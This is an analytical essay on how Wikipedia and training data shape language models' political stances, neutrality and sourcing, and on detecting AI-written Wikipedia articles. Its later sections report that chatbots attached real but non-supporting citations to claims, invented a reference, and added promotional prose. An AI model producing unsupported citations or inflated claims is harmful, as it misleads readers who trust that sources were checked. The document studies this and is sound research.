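All six datasets had more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, and the post-training datasets were the most lopsided. The confidence intervals are narrow (1.73 to 1.82 for Dolma 3), but they only account for sampling error, and the labels are a bigger source of uncertainty.

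The classifier's errors could make the ratios in the table too low or too high. On 2,923 news articles rated by human experts, it found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher. It also labeled 14% of the neutral articles left or right. That rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, because only 6% of Dolma 3's documents received a political label. But even a 1% rate would mean about 4,450 neutral documents with a political label, nearly a sixth of all the documents that received one.

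The classifier's instructions are also a concern because they list "estate tax" as an example of left-leaning language and "death tax" as right-leaning, the same pair that Greenstein and Zhu used on Wikipedia's articles. A classifier with these instructions might likewise count some formal writing as left-wing, especially in an encyclopedia.

Ceron and colleagues made a second estimate, based on the documents' news outlets, that relied less on the classifier. Among documents from outlets with a known lean, 80% to 86% were from left-leaning ones, depending on the corpus. This does not strongly confirm the first estimate, because the list has 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones. If every outlet had supplied the same number of documents, the left-leaning share would have been 79%.

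Even so, the pretraining corpora probably lean left on this American definition of left and right, since all four, from three different developers, had ratios well above 1. The size of the lean is much less certain.

### The same slant without Wikipedia

RefinedWeb is a useful comparison because it leaves out Wikipedia. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes an effort to show that filtered web pages alone could produce a good model. The developers blocked wikipedia.org and other well-known sources of high-quality text so that anyone could add separate copies of those sources without duplication. They also filtered for quality with hand-tuned rules instead of a classifier that looked for pages resembling Wikipedia, which removes one indirect way the encyclopedia could influence the corpus.

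RefinedWeb, which doesn't include Wikipedia, had a left-to-right ratio of 2.27. The Pile and Dolma 3, which both include it, had ratios of 2.55 and 1.77. If Wikipedia were the main source of the slant, RefinedWeb should have had the lowest ratio.

The two older corpora are even more alike on particular issues. Ceron and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, decide whether each political document supported or opposed eight broad policies. A corpus's stance on a policy is

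(supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

RefinedWeb had 839 documents in favour of more environmental protection and 217 against, so its stance on that issue is (839 − 217) ÷ (839 + 217) = 0.59. The same calculation gives these stances on the other issues.

| Policy | RefinedWeb (Wikipedia blocked) | The Pile (Wikipedia included) |
|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | +0.59 | +0.54 |
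| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | +0.52 | +0.51 |
| Larger welfare state | +0.36 | +0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Budget cuts and spending restraint | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Free markets and deregulation | −0.49 | −0.47 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.997. Wikipedia is clearly not necessary for a corpus to have these stances.

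We can't tell from the comparison how much Wikipedia adds when it is included, because it makes up only about 1% of The Pile, depending on how one counts repeated passes. Even if as many as 10% of its articles leaned left, they would contribute only about 0.1 percentage points to the 4.46% of documents with a left-wing label. These columns would therefore look much the same whether Wikipedia was strongly slanted or perfectly balanced. A small source can still matter for subjects on which little else exists, but the eight policies are broad ones, such as migration, with plenty of other web text about them.

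RefinedWeb isn't free of Wikipedia's content either. The block applied to the site's own address, so copies and paraphrases elsewhere could get through.

A model that had never trained on Wikipedia would be better still. Ceron and colleagues list Falcon2-11B as one, but this is probably a mistake. *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (Malartic, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes a mix that was roughly three-quarters to six-sevenths RefinedWeb in the first three stages of training. The rest came from chosen collections of code, books, conversations and other material, including encyclopedias. The last 500 billion tokens came from a private mix whose contents the report doesn't itemise. The developers of the earlier Falcon models had also added Wikipedia to RefinedWeb, as part of a "technical" category that made up about 2% of the data, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language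 Models* (2023). RefinedWeb therefore works as a comparison corpus, but Falcon2-11B probably can't be used as a model trained without Wikipedia.

### Do models follow their own corpus?

Ceron and colleagues also tested whether the models' stances matched those of their training data. They used 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party, for example that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They wrote each statement in six ways, paired each wording with 12 sets of instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination, which gave 2,160 answers per statement. They averaged the answers into a score from −1 to 1 on each of the eight policies.

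The models mostly supported and opposed the same policies as their training data. The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven model-dataset pairs. It ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 for the five pairs involving versions of Olmo 3, and was 0.88 for Falcon2. For Pythia it was 0.66, which wasn't statistically significant, partly because the model gave so many invalid answers.

Each correlation is based on only eight points, so the evidence that a model's political leanings come from its training data is weaker than it looks. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98 for Falcon2 and from −0.09 to 0.93 for Pythia. At the low ends of those ranges, a model's leanings would be only loosely related to those in its training data, or not related at all.

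The wording of the policies is another problem, because a left-wing model would support the first four in the table and oppose the last four. Any model that leans left on most issues will therefore correlate highly with any corpus that does too, whether or not it learned anything from that corpus. A hypothetical model that scored +1 on each of the first four policies and −1 on each of the last four would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, slightly higher than that of Falcon2, which was trained on it.

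The correlations also can't show which corpus a model learned from. Ceron and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between the stances of Falcon2 and RefinedWeb, and 0.997 between those of RefinedWeb and The Pile. Falcon2's correlation with The Pile, which it did not train on, must therefore be between about 0.84 and 0.91. A more informative test would use many more policies, word them all so that support is the left-wing answer, and check whether each model leans furthest left on the same issues as its own corpus.

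Ceron and colleagues say that their results are associative and don't show that changing the data would change the model by a corresponding amount. Their most useful finding for the puzzle about base models may be that Olmo 3's base model already leaned in the same directions as the finished assistant, only less consistently. This suggests that some of the lean was there before post-training, but it doesn't show how much would have survived post-training that pushed in the opposite direction.

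### When post-training sets the stances

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the examples of good answers. Preference optimisation, which uses the comparisons between pairs of answers, often comes next.

*Value Drifts* tracked four base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, through both stages. At regular intervals, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics and used GPT-4o to classify the stances in its answers.

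Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning, and its direction depended on the dataset. In WildChat, a dataset of real people's conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral. In Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers written by a model, 67% were supportive. On immigration, WildChat raised one Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and after only 9% of training that probability was close to its peak. Alpaca raised the same model's probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and of a supportive answer by 0.15.

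Both versions started from the same base model, so they had trained on exactly the same amount of Wikipedia. If a moderate amount of fine-tuning can make one of them mostly neutral about immigration and the other more supportive, a chatbot's answers on such topics are a poor guide to what it learned from the encyclopedia. A neutral answer may come from imitating another chatbot. (Companies also give their assistants explicit rules about political neutrality.)

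Preference optimisation on two popular datasets changed the model's positions much less. In most of the pairs, the better and worse answers took about the same position and differed in things like length and tone, so they did little to train the model towards a different one. On climate change, though, one method raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27 and another by 0.20, so *Value Drifts* is a bit too strong in describing the effect as minimal to none.

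The researchers then made 9,453 pairs in which the two answers took opposite sides. The effect now depended on the training method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on the pairs, raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the preferred answers matched the model's existing leaning, but moved the model only part of the way when they opposed it. PPO, an older method that penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, hardly changed the stance in either direction.

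### Exaggerating a majority

Real training data contains a mixture of opinions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used questions from American opinion surveys to test whether a model trained on a 70–30 mixture would reflect it. They kept only questions to which two groups gave different majority answers: 200 for Democrats and Republicans, 156 for two education groups and 104 for two religious groups. They rewrote part of each set in 25 ways to make training examples and held back the rest to test whether a preference would spread to new questions.

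For each pair of groups they built 11 datasets, in which the share of answers from the first group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They used these to train three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. After training, they counted how many of a model's answers matched each group's majority answer:

agreement = matches with group 1 ÷ (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

A score of 0.5 means the model agrees with both groups equally. If 70% of the training answers were Democratic and the trained model scored 0.9, it would have exaggerated the majority by 0.2.

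The models did exaggerate, on all three pairs of groups and with every training method. The effect remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities of all the answers, so it didn't come only from the model always giving its most likely answer, which would turn a 70% chance of a Democratic answer into a Democratic answer every time. It also remained when they mixed in ordinary training tasks. On questions that the training data didn't cover, the preference moved in the same direction but by less, and it levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers.

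The training method mattered more than the choice of model or group. Every model began with supervised fine-tuning, and those that stopped there or finished with DPO exaggerated the most. Exaggeration was lowest in models that finished with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers and learns from the ones with the highest rewards. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement scores came close to the actual mixture, though the majority still had more influence than the minority.

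This makes the ratio of 6.28 in Olmo 3's example answers more important than it looked. Only about 2.6% of those examples were political, but a model that exaggerates a 70–30 split may well exaggerate one of about 86–14 too. However, the experiment was very different from normal post-training. Its datasets consisted of multiple-choice opinions, while the left-leaning documents in Olmo 3's data could be about many subjects, and many of them may contain no opinion that a user would ask for.

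### What can undo a preference?

To test whether more training could remove a preference, Liu and colleagues made 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then trained each version further on all 11 mixtures.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning restored balance in every case. Whatever the model's starting point, a mixture with 40% to 60% Democratic answers brought its agreement score back to 0.5. With DPO, a balanced mixture barely moved the models, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of answers from the other side. Some of the sequences that included GRPO could not restore balance with any mixture. These results fit fairly well with *Value Drifts*, where supervised fine-tuning also changed stances easily and models were hard to move against their existing lean with DPO.

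A balanced score doesn't always reveal a model's training history. Liu and colleagues tried to flip the finished models' answers, either by adding an instruction to the prompt or by training them a little more on the opposite side's answers. The table shows the share of Democratic answers that became Republican in three kinds of model, all of which favoured Democratic answers after three stages of training.

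| Preference after the first stage | Instruction to give the other side's answer | More training on the other side's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 11% | 28% |
| Neutral | 54% | 41% |
| Republican | 6% | 83% |

The models that had once given Republican answers appeared as Democratic as the others and were even less affected by the instruction, but a little training made most of their answers Republican again.

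If pretraining works like the first stage of this experiment, a political lean from pretraining could survive balanced post-training and reappear when someone fine-tunes the model for another purpose. That similarity is far from certain, because the first stage was fine-tuning on survey answers alone, which gives a model a much stronger and more focused preference than scattered encyclopedia articles would. Evidence about pretraining itself is mixed. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, pretraining text still affected a model's behaviour after post-training, though less strongly, while the compassion that Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained into a model almost vanished after training on 5,000 examples of ordinary instructions.

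### Passing a preference on without mentioning it

Developers often train a smaller model on a large model's answers, which is called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether the smaller model also picks up the larger one's political and other preferences. They took pairs of Llama 3.1 8B models that favoured opposite groups and had each one answer 5,000 questions from a standard test. The three tests they used covered working out what a pronoun refers to, general academic knowledge and school maths, and none asked for opinions. The researchers then trained smaller models on the answers and gave these models the opinion questions.

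The students of the two teachers differed in the same direction as their teachers on all three tests, for all three pairs of groups and for all three student models, two of which came from different model families (Qwen and OLMo). The gap was smallest for the Qwen student. The gap also appeared on opinion questions that the teachers had never trained on.

The maths result is the most surprising, because a worked solution to a problem about apples has no obvious way to convey a preference for one party's opinions. The maths answers were free text, so Liu and colleagues rule out one simple explanation, that the students had copied a habit of choosing certain option numbers. They don't identify what the students picked up instead.

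So searching a model's post-training data for political content or encyclopedia articles could miss some of Wikipedia's influence. Models wrote much of the data that developers use at this stage, including the answers in WildChat and Alpaca. A lean that one model took from Wikipedia, or from the newspapers its editors cite, might reach another model through answers about unrelated subjects. But Liu and colleagues deliberately gave the teachers in this experiment strong preferences, so it doesn't show whether a mild lean would also get through.

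### Gender, geography and culture

The political results don't necessarily apply to Wikipedia's other biases. When Liu and colleagues gave their models three standard tests of social bias, the scores did not consistently change with the models' political leanings. Feng and colleagues did find some connection when they turned their partisan versions of RoBERTa into hate speech detectors. The versions trained on left-wing text were generally better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, while those trained on right-wing text tended to be better at detecting it against white people and men. The differences were mostly a point or two.

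None of these experiments separates Wikipedia's effect on models' gender, geographic or cultural biases from that of other text, and shared causes are at least as much of a problem here as in politics. Only about a fifth of English Wikipedia's biographies are about women, but newspapers, textbooks and history books also underrepresent women. If a model names ten physicists and nine are men, it could have learned that pattern from any of these sources, or from a list of Nobel laureates. The same is true of a model that lists European philosophers first.

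Wikipedia does, however, provide something close to a natural experiment on salience. The gender gap in articles about American biology professors reversed between 2018 and 2024, mostly because volunteers chose to write about the women. A researcher could train otherwise identical models on copies of Wikipedia from those two years, ask each model for leading biologists in various fields, and count how often it names the professors who gained an article in between. The rest of the training text, including press coverage, would be the same for both models, so any increase would have to come from Wikipedia.

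## Do models learn neutrality and sourcing, or only the tone?

A model trained on millions of Wikipedia articles can easily imitate their style, with attributed opinions, few adjectives and a citation after every sentence, although its tone is less reliable than one might expect. An editor who follows the rules also has to judge whether a word is loaded in its context and whether the cited source supports the claim. Researchers found that models from 2023 and 2024 were poor at recognising loaded language. In 2026, people who train new Wikipedia editors still found that chatbots' claims often didn't match their citations.

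### Spotting a biased passage

In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can apply NPOV to short passages. The study, first posted in 2024, used GPT-3.5, Mistral Medium and a January 2024 version of GPT-4. The passages came from a collection of edits made between 2004 and 2019 in which editors gave neutrality as their reason for rewriting the text. The study treated each original as biased and each rewrite as neutral. The collection covers only loaded language, so the study didn't test due weight.

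Each model classified 300 passages, half of them biased, under six prompts. Some prompts gave only a minimal definition of neutrality, while others included Wikipedia's guidelines. Half the prompts also contained ten examples that editors had already judged.

The models correctly judged whether a passage was biased or neutral 58% of the time on average, when guessing would have scored 50%. GPT-4 averaged 61% and GPT-3.5 55%, and the best combination of model and prompt reached about 64%. Giving a model the text of the neutrality policy made no significant difference. Without examples, GPT-3.5 called 83% of the passages biased, while Mistral Medium called too many of them neutral. The easiest passages to judge were those with an obvious sign of bias, such as the word "brilliant".

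These scores are low, but the test is hard and its labels are questionable. Each label reflects one editor's decision, and the models saw the passage without the rest of the article. One passage labeled neutral is the edited sentence saying that the herbal medicine clinic "treats" many conditions. A model that called it biased would be marked wrong, even though that seems like the better judgment. Nobody gave the same passages to a panel of Wikipedia editors, so we don't know what a good score would be. In earlier research that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite, crowdworkers asked to find the one biased word in an edit succeeded only 37% of the time.

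There doesn't seem to be a published rerun with current models, which are far more capable. The closest study is *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), in which newer models rated whole articles on a five-point scale, using a definition of neutrality adapted from NPOV. Rewording the prompt left 86% of the ratings unchanged and switched only about 4% between positive and negative. The newer models are therefore fairly consistent, but this doesn't show that they agree with Wikipedia's editors.

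Models can learn more of the editors' judgment from editors' past decisions. Johnson and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on these decisions have generally been good at detecting NPOV violations in an article's tone. General-purpose models train mostly on finished articles, so it makes sense that they would learn what neutral prose looks like without learning exactly what editors object to.

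### Rewriting it

Ashkinaze and colleagues also had GPT-4 rewrite each of 200 biased passages under four conditions. It rewrote each passage both directly and after criticising it, in each case with and without an instruction to change only what was necessary.

They compared the words GPT-4 removed with the words Wikipedia's editors had removed:

- recall = words that both removed ÷ all words the editor removed
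- precision = words that both removed ÷ all words the model removed

Suppose an editor cut four words and the model cut eight, including three of the editor's four. Recall would be 3/4, or 75%, and precision 3/8, or 37.5%. The real averages were similar, at 79% and 37%. GPT-4 removed most of the words the editors removed, but also many that they kept. It changed about 14 words per passage, compared with the editors' four, counting both additions and removals but leaving out common words such as "the". Editors mostly deleted words, but GPT-4 added more than it deleted. The instruction to change only what was necessary raised precision but lowered recall. For direct rewrites, precision rose from 37% to 47% and recall fell from 77% to 67%.

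One passage said that a language was "unfortunately" rarely used by residents of Java, especially because they thought it out of date. The editor removed only "unfortunately". GPT-4's direct rewrite also changed "especially because" to "possibly because", which makes the claim less certain. The version with a criticism step replaced the reason with "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences", which sounds scholarly but omits that residents thought the language out of date. A source that supported the original sentence might not support either rewrite.

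Lay readers mostly preferred GPT-4's versions anyway. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed 147 American crowdworkers the original passage with two unlabelled rewrites, one by an editor and one by GPT-4. The crowdworkers judged GPT-4's more neutral in 70% of comparisons and more fluent in 61%. They had to pick one. In a pilot that allowed ties, 21% of ratings were ties, but GPT-4 still led. GPT-4 had also tidied up grammar and style, which may have influenced the judgments of neutrality.

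So GPT-4 was fairly good at writing prose that the public considers neutral. If developers reward a model for answers that people like, they may be teaching it the public's idea of neutrality, which differs somewhat from the editors'.

### Applying a rule as a community does

Wikipedia's guidelines tell editors to prefer non-judgmental language, but they can't list every word that is judgmental in some context, so editors decide case by case. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite research on the clean coal technology article, which found that editors rewrote 39 facts a total of 142 times over three years. An experienced editor knows the outcomes of many such arguments, and applying the norm as the community does depends partly on that knowledge.

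One passage in the detection test describes an advertisement that called Barack Obama a "hypocrite" for not supporting armed guards in schools while his own children had armed protection. Editors had left the word in. The sentence attributes it to the ad, and a reader can't understand a dispute about an attack ad without knowing what the ad said. GPT-4 marked the passage as biased because "hypocrite" was "an opinion stated as a fact". It had found the most loaded word and quoted a real rule, but the rule doesn't apply to an attributed opinion.

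Another passage describes a wrestler's "gimmick". An editor kept the word, but the models removed it, and one replaced it with "persona". Ashkinaze and colleagues think the models arguably applied NPOV more faithfully than the editor did. But "gimmick" is the ordinary term in professional wrestling for a performer's character, so an editor who follows the sport might see nothing to fix. In one version, GPT-4 wrote that the herbal medicine clinic "claims to treat" various conditions. This is better than asserting that it treats them, but editors avoid "claims" too.

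The researchers picked out these few cases, and some favour the models. But the cases suggest that a model can state a rule, and even explain it, without being able to predict when editors would use it.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Verifiability needs a separate test, because a sentence can be neutral even if no source supports it. The best evidence comes from Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains students and academics to edit and brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors. In January 2026, Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* described a check of 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 178 of them, and staff spent a month comparing those articles with their sources.

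They expected to find invented references, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two-thirds failed verification because they made plausible claims and cited real, relevant sources that didn't contain them. In most of the flagged articles, this was true of nearly every cited sentence.

An article might say "The dam displaced 4,000 villagers" and cite a respectable history of the river. The book exists and has a chapter on the dam, but it doesn't give the number, which might still be right. The sentence looks exactly like one that an editor has checked, so readers would have to open the book to find out that nobody checked it.

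Wiki Education checked only the flagged articles, so there is no figure for how often its participants' other articles fail. Human editors also misread sources and cite books they haven't opened. The flagged text dates from mid-2025 or earlier, when many students were using weaker chatbots. Still, ordinary carelessness doesn't easily explain the failure of nearly every cited sentence.

A year later, the mid-2026 update of Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) still called verifiability a central concern. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) summarises a panel held on 2 September. Sage Ross, the organisation's chief technology officer, said there that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that linking a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down". Oliver Wunsch, an art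 historian who assigns Wikipedia articles at Boston College, said he could always find some failure of verifiability in his students' flagged text. He added that chatbots favour free web pages over authoritative books and paywalled scholarship.

These are the impressions of people who mostly see text that a detector has already flagged, and the detector's chief executive was also on the panel. Nobody has published a failure rate for the latest models. The panelists' remarks also concern ordinary use, in which a student asks a chatbot for an article. They don't show what a model would do if someone gave it the sources and had it check each sentence against them.

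These failures probably happen partly because a chatbot can write a claim from what it learned in training and then attach a reference that looks suitable, whereas a careful editor reads the source first and then writes down what it says. In pretraining, the model learned that encyclopedic sentences end with citations, but the training text usually didn't show whether the cited book supported the sentence. Models do seem useful for the earlier steps of editing. When Wiki Education surveyed students in seven classes, 87% of the 102 responses about using AI tools called them helpful, for tasks such as finding sources and spotting gaps in articles.

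### Promotional prose and borrowed rules

Language models often write effusively even when asked for an encyclopedic style, according to Wikipedia's guide Signs of AI writing, as it stood in October 2026. A model that had absorbed Wikipedia's dry house style should not do this. Models describe towns as "nestled" in regions and having a "rich cultural heritage". A 2024 addition to the article on the Statistical Institute of Catalonia called its founding "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". Some editors write in their edit summaries that a rewrite removed promotional language when it added some. The Wikipedia editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) also complained about an overly positive tone.

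The volunteers who maintain the guide also clean up AI-written text, and they blame models' tendency to drift towards generic statements. Writing about famous people tends to be flattering, so a model replaces an unusual fact with common praise. For example, "inventor of the first train-coupling device" becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry". Post-training may add to this by rewarding prose that pleases most people. If the volunteers are right, the rest of the web and post-training can override the style a model learns from the encyclopedia.

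According to the guide, newer models are more subtle and avoid obvious superlatives. By October 2026, the most common signs in new text included vague statements that someone was "associated with" something, remarks about which sources were available, and a formulaic emphasis on media coverage. When someone asks a model for a Wikipedia article, the result often repeats phrases from Wikipedia's guidelines, such as "independent coverage". The model puts into the article an argument that an editor would make on a talk page to show that the subject deserves one.

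In August 2025, for instance, someone edited the article on a pancake restaurant in Adelaide to say that ABC News had mentioned the restaurant in reports about nearby incidents, "underscoring its role as a well-known late-night venue". The cited reference didn't exist. The sentence presents the restaurant as notable and names a news outlet as its source, but it breaks the verifiability rule and probably the rule against original research.

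The guide is an advice page based on examples that volunteers noticed, so it can't show how common any of these habits are. Model-written text that is accurate, plain and well sourced would be much less likely to end up on the list.

### Which news sources do models trust?

A model might also have learned which outlets Wikipedia's editors trust. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) showed that many models strongly prefer some sources to others. The researchers gave twelve models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. The larger models had clear favourites and ranked the outlets similarly. In a second test, with real coverage of 3,855 events, swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any source did little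 to stop this.

To see whether the training data explained the models' preferences, Khan and colleagues counted how often each outlet's name appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of text. Fox News had high counts and a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high rankings, so frequency alone doesn't explain the preferences. A model could still have learned its preferences from what people say about the outlets. Post-training also matters, since two models built on the same Llama base model had markedly different preferences.

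None of this was compared with Wikipedia's "perennial sources" list. Researchers more often use outside ratings. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), for example, used those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a model wrote fact-checking notes for the social network X, and its sources had higher credibility ratings on average than those of human note writers. It cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for the humans. A Wikipedia editor would probably approve of that, but the model also cited Wikipedia in 7.2% of its notes, and Wikipedia's rules don't allow Wikipedia as a source.

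*What did Elon change?* (2025) did use the list to compare citations in Wikipedia and Grokipedia. Wikipedia had 4.4 citations of "generally reliable" sources for every citation of a "generally unreliable" one, and Grokipedia had 1.4. Grok evidently didn't reproduce the editors' choices. But its developers set it up to write a rival encyclopedia, so this may not be how a model chooses sources by default.

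A model's high opinion of Reuters is weak evidence of Wikipedia's influence, because journalists and academics share that opinion. The list's narrower ratings, such as the October 2020 cutoff for CNET and the exception for politics at HuffPost, would make a better test. Researchers could attach these outlets' names to otherwise identical stories with different dates and subjects. A model that trusted a CNET story from 2019 more than one from 2022 would have learned a fairly specific distinction, though not necessarily from Wikipedia, since the press also covered CNET's decline.

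### How developers define neutrality

Developers also try to make models neutral after pretraining. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In the first version, from May 2024, OpenAI told the assistant to describe the significant views on a disputed subject, particularly those supported by reliable sources, and to attribute them accurately. This is very close to NPOV, but the Model Spec based the attention each view should get on how widely it was supported and the evidence for it, while NPOV uses only its prominence in reliable sources. A belief held by half the population but almost no experts could therefore get more space from the chatbot than from the encyclopedia. OpenAI also let developers who build on its models ask for a different approach, an option that Wikipedia's editors don't have.

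In October 2025, OpenAI published an evaluation of political bias that used about 500 questions on 100 topics. A model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, expressing political opinions as its own, covering one side more than another, and refusing to engage without good reason. Only lopsided coverage resembles a breach of due weight, and none of the five faults concerns whether a source supports the answer.

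Anthropic's November 2025 test used 1,350 pairs of requests with opposite political slants. One request might ask the model to defend the Democrats' health policy and the other to defend the Republicans'. A grading model checked whether the two answers were equally thorough and willing. Both answers can be one-sided, so a model could pass this part of the test with two answers that each violate NPOV. Symmetry is a reasonable goal for a chatbot that helps people of all parties, but Wikipedia's editors aim to cover views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources.

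Researchers have also trained models directly to follow something like Wikipedia's neutrality rule. *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to make a model's answers on sensitive subjects more neutral. Since post-training can change a model's stances too, a chatbot's balanced answer may reflect its developer's rules more than Wikipedia's.

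### Is neutrality possible at all?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no model can be fully neutral, in the sense of not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Moderate views are a political position too, so there is no neutral point between left and right. Staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. Even a commitment to neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance. The paper adds that training data and human raters introduce biases, and that a model whose answers vary at random will sometimes lean one way even if it is balanced on average.

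They still think developers should try to approximate neutrality, because it can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to do it. The table shows what they think each one sacrifices.

| Approach | What it involves | What it sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | Usefulness, user's control |
| Avoidance | Giving related facts without answering the question | Clarity, user's control |
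| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | Labelling the bias in an answer | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | Giving everyone much the same answer, whoever they are | User's control |
| Reflective neutrality | Matching the model's leaning to the user's | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | Disclosing the model's overall bias | Safety, fairness |
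| Diversity | Having many models with different leanings | Safety, clarity |

Avoiding a question can still favor one side. If a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools and the model gives only the current share, the user may take the answer as an endorsement of that share.

NPOV is closest to reasonable pluralism. Fisher and colleagues worry that people disagree about which views are reasonable, and that equal space can make a weak view look strong. Due weight addresses both concerns because editors use reliable sources to decide which views to include and how much space to give each.

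A defender of NPOV could therefore reply that Wikipedia never had the goal this argument criticizes. Its editors try to describe a dispute rather than find its midpoint, and they can do this well or badly even if no political position is neutral. The point about random variation is also weak support for calling neutrality "impossible", because it concerns how often a model errs, and developers can reduce that.

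The reply rebuts the claim that there is no neutral midpoint, but not the claim that neutrality always rests on some values. Someone has to decide which sources are reliable, and a person who distrusts universities and large newspapers will not accept the result as neutral. Wikipedia's editors handle this by keeping the decision open to challenge. Ashkinaze and colleagues quote the scholar Joseph Reagle, who wrote that Wikipedians understand neutrality less as an end result than "as a process". A reader who thinks an article gives a view too little space can bring better sources to its talk page and sometimes get it changed for everyone. A chatbot's user can also object, but the correction usually lasts only for that conversation.

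## How does model-written text get into Wikipedia, and how much of it stays?

Anyone can paste a chatbot's answer into Wikipedia's edit box, and many people do. In August 2024, detection software flagged about 5% of new English articles. Later estimates using Pangram, the detector that Wiki Education uses, put the share at about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15–16% in early 2026. These figures cover only recent additions and submissions. Model-written text is probably still a very small part of the encyclopedia as a whole, though there is no good measurement of how much of it survives.

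English Wikipedia's editors banned most uses of language models in March 2026. Model-written text can still get in when editors don't notice it, or as a translation. It can also get in indirectly, when an editor cites a news site written by a model.

### How two detectors arrived at 5%

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran two detectors on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. GPTZero, a commercial product, estimates the probability that a model wrote the whole text. Binoculars, which is open source, passes the text through two related language models and calculates

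score = log(perplexity) ÷ log(cross-perplexity)

The score is the text's perplexity under one model divided by the cross-perplexity, which measures how unexpected one model's predictions for the same text are under the other. People usually write less predictably than models do, so a low score suggests a machine wrote the text. Dividing by the cross-perplexity helps account for unusual subjects, which make text harder to predict whoever wrote it.

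Both detectors produce a number, and whoever uses them must choose a threshold for flagging text as model-written. A stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer people's writing but misses more model-written text. Brooks and colleagues set their thresholds using 2,965 articles from before March 2022, when hardly anyone was writing with language models. They aimed to have each detector flag no more than 1% of these articles, since nearly all such flags had to be false positives. Using Wikipedia articles made sense because Binoculars tends to wrongly flag text its models were trained on, which includes Wikipedia.

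At these thresholds, GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles (5.36%) and Binoculars flagged 96 (3.3%). Subtracting the expected 1% of false positives from the higher figure gives 4.36%, which Brooks and colleagues treat as a lower bound. That bound is slightly too high, because GPTZero flagged 39 of the old articles (1.3%), more than the intended 1%. Binoculars flagged 31 (1.0%).

The overlap between the detectors is more informative. They agreed on 45 of the new articles but on none of the old ones, so it is very likely that models wrote nearly all of those 45. The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many articles both detectors missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish:

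1. Remove the expected false positives, about 29 per detector. GPTZero then has about 127 real finds and Binoculars about 67.
2. Binoculars found 45 of GPTZero's 127, or 35%.
3. If Binoculars finds 35% of all model-written articles, and it found 67, the total is about 67 ÷ 0.35, or roughly 190.

That is about 6.5% of the sample. The method assumes that the two detectors make mistakes independently, but both probably catch the most obvious cases, so the true share was probably higher still.

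Brooks and colleagues read the edit histories of the 45 articles to find out why people had used a model. Eight of the articles advertised something, such as a small business or a website. One described a British house with supposedly notable former residents, and the volunteer who deleted it noticed that the house was for sale. Another eight promoted a view on politics or history. One user changed the listed outcome of an Albanian conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory" and within the hour created a new article about an uprising in the same place. Editors later deleted the new article and banned the user for running several accounts.

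Other authors seemed to know their subject and to use a model to write faster. They produced dozens of articles on snakes, fungi or Indian food, often with good citations. Three of the 45 articles were declared translations. But on average, the articles that either detector flagged had about 30% fewer footnotes per sentence than new articles generally, and less than a quarter as many links for their length.

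### What detectors miss

People who have a model write a whole article are easier to catch than people who use one for help with a paragraph. For *TSM-Bench*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) had six models do tasks that Wikipedia's editors say they use models for: writing paragraphs from retrieved sources, continuing a paragraph that a person had started, summarising an article for its opening section, and rewriting biased passages to make them neutral.

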